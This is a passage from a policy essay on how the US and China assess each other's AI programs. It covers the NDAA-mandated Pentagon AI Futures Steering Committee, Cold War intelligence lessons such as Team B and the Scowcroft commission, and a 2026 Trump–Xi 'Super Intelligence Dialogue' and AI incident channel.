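One country can benefit from better assessment even if its rival doesn't copy it. In the earlier example with Richardson's equations, both countries ended up with far fewer arms when only one of them overestimated the other than when both did. But the country with the better assessment ended up slightly behind, and its leaders would have to accept that.

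### Must the Pentagon compare both sides?

Congress has told the Pentagon to study advanced AI, but not to compare the two countries' programs. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 required the defence secretary to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the committee's instructions. One clause covers how adversaries might develop and use AI, including any attempt to build AGI, and a separate clause covers how advanced AI would affect the Pentagon's own operations. The section also doesn't require a forecast of how adversaries would respond to what the Pentagon adopts.

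The committee's members could add both, and they would have to publish the unclassified part of their report. But they may have little time. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget and that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due on 31 January 2027. At the end of June 2026 there was still no public sign that the committee existed, though the Pentagon didn't have to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in March and suggested that the committee look at the competition with China.

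The deadlines also put the assessment of adversaries first. The committee must report on adversaries in January 2027, but the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish assessing the major AI systems it uses itself. Even then, it can leave out systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research or testing. A Chinese analyst would surely want to know about these systems, because they could include some of the most powerful ones, as Basumallik and colleagues point out.

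The Pentagon has also been short of people to examine its own use of AI. It gave an office responsibility for this in 2022, but by February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten posts, according to a finding by Congress's auditors reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The office checks whether the military uses AI responsibly and has no duty to study how foreigners see that use. But an assessor would need the kind of information it is supposed to collect to describe the American program accurately.

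### Competing teams and outside review

A second team can challenge assumptions the first has stopped noticing, but the 1976 Team B experiment did little to improve accuracy. It encouraged the Air Force's intelligence chiefs, who already agreed with Team B, and made some CIA judgments more cautious and equivocal. Garthoff says that where later estimates did move towards Team B's view, analysts were responding to new evidence, not to Team B's arguments. He thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C".

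Part of the problem was that officials picked members already known to be more sceptical of Soviet aims. A competing team for AI might do more good with a different task, such as writing the assessment of the United States that a well-informed analyst in Beijing would write. Even hawkish members would have to work out which American programs mattered most to China, and the analysts preparing the main estimate could then use the answer.

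Agencies can also record their disagreements in a single estimate, which sometimes preserves a two-sided judgment that officials want removed. In 1969 analysts wrote that even if the Soviet Union sought superiority, it couldn't expect to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected through an aide, and the director of central intelligence removed the passage. The State Department's intelligence bureau put it back as a dissent. But by the late 1980s, Garthoff writes, dissents often led only to a "sterile standoff" in which each agency stated its view and nobody tested it.

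Outside review worked better in 1983, when a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft examined the fear that Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. Its members relied on the same exaggerated estimate of Soviet accuracy as everyone else. They still concluded that the danger was less serious than it seemed, because the United States had bombers and submarines in case its silo-based missiles were lost. Since they considered the whole American force, the error about Soviet accuracy affected their conclusion less.

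That protection depends on having something in reserve. Some people expect a lead in AI to give a country the power to disarm its rival. If it did, an error about the rival's progress would matter much more, and reviewers might find nothing on their own side to offset it.

### Talking to the rival

Analysts who meet foreign experts can find out what someone on the other side actually thinks. Imagining a rival's point of view can't provide that, and in one experiment it made Chinese respondents more hawkish. For example, an American who believes that Amodei's appeals to democracy reassure foreigners would learn something from the sceptical Chinese attendee whom Zhang met in Seoul. Such conversations are a small and unrepresentative sample, and Chinese experts can't always speak freely, so the conversations are most useful for raising questions to check against other evidence.

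Official talks carry more weight, but officials also have more reason to bargain or mislead. In September 2026, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump held a three-day summit in Washington and agreed to establish a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications, and that analysts valued the new working groups even though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

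None of these steps limits what either country can build. An incident channel could help officials tell a malfunction from an attack, but they wouldn't learn from it how advanced the other country's models are or why it is building them. The dialogue could cover those subjects if both governments were willing. More openness isn't always safer, since a leader who learns that the race is close may cut back on testing. But each government could at least explain which of the other's programs alarm it most.

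According to the White House, the United States and China agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention superintelligence, so an analyst who finds the phrase in future Chinese statements could mistake a diplomatic courtesy for a change of aims.

The governments also left the incident channel largely undefined. Berkowitz reports that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.
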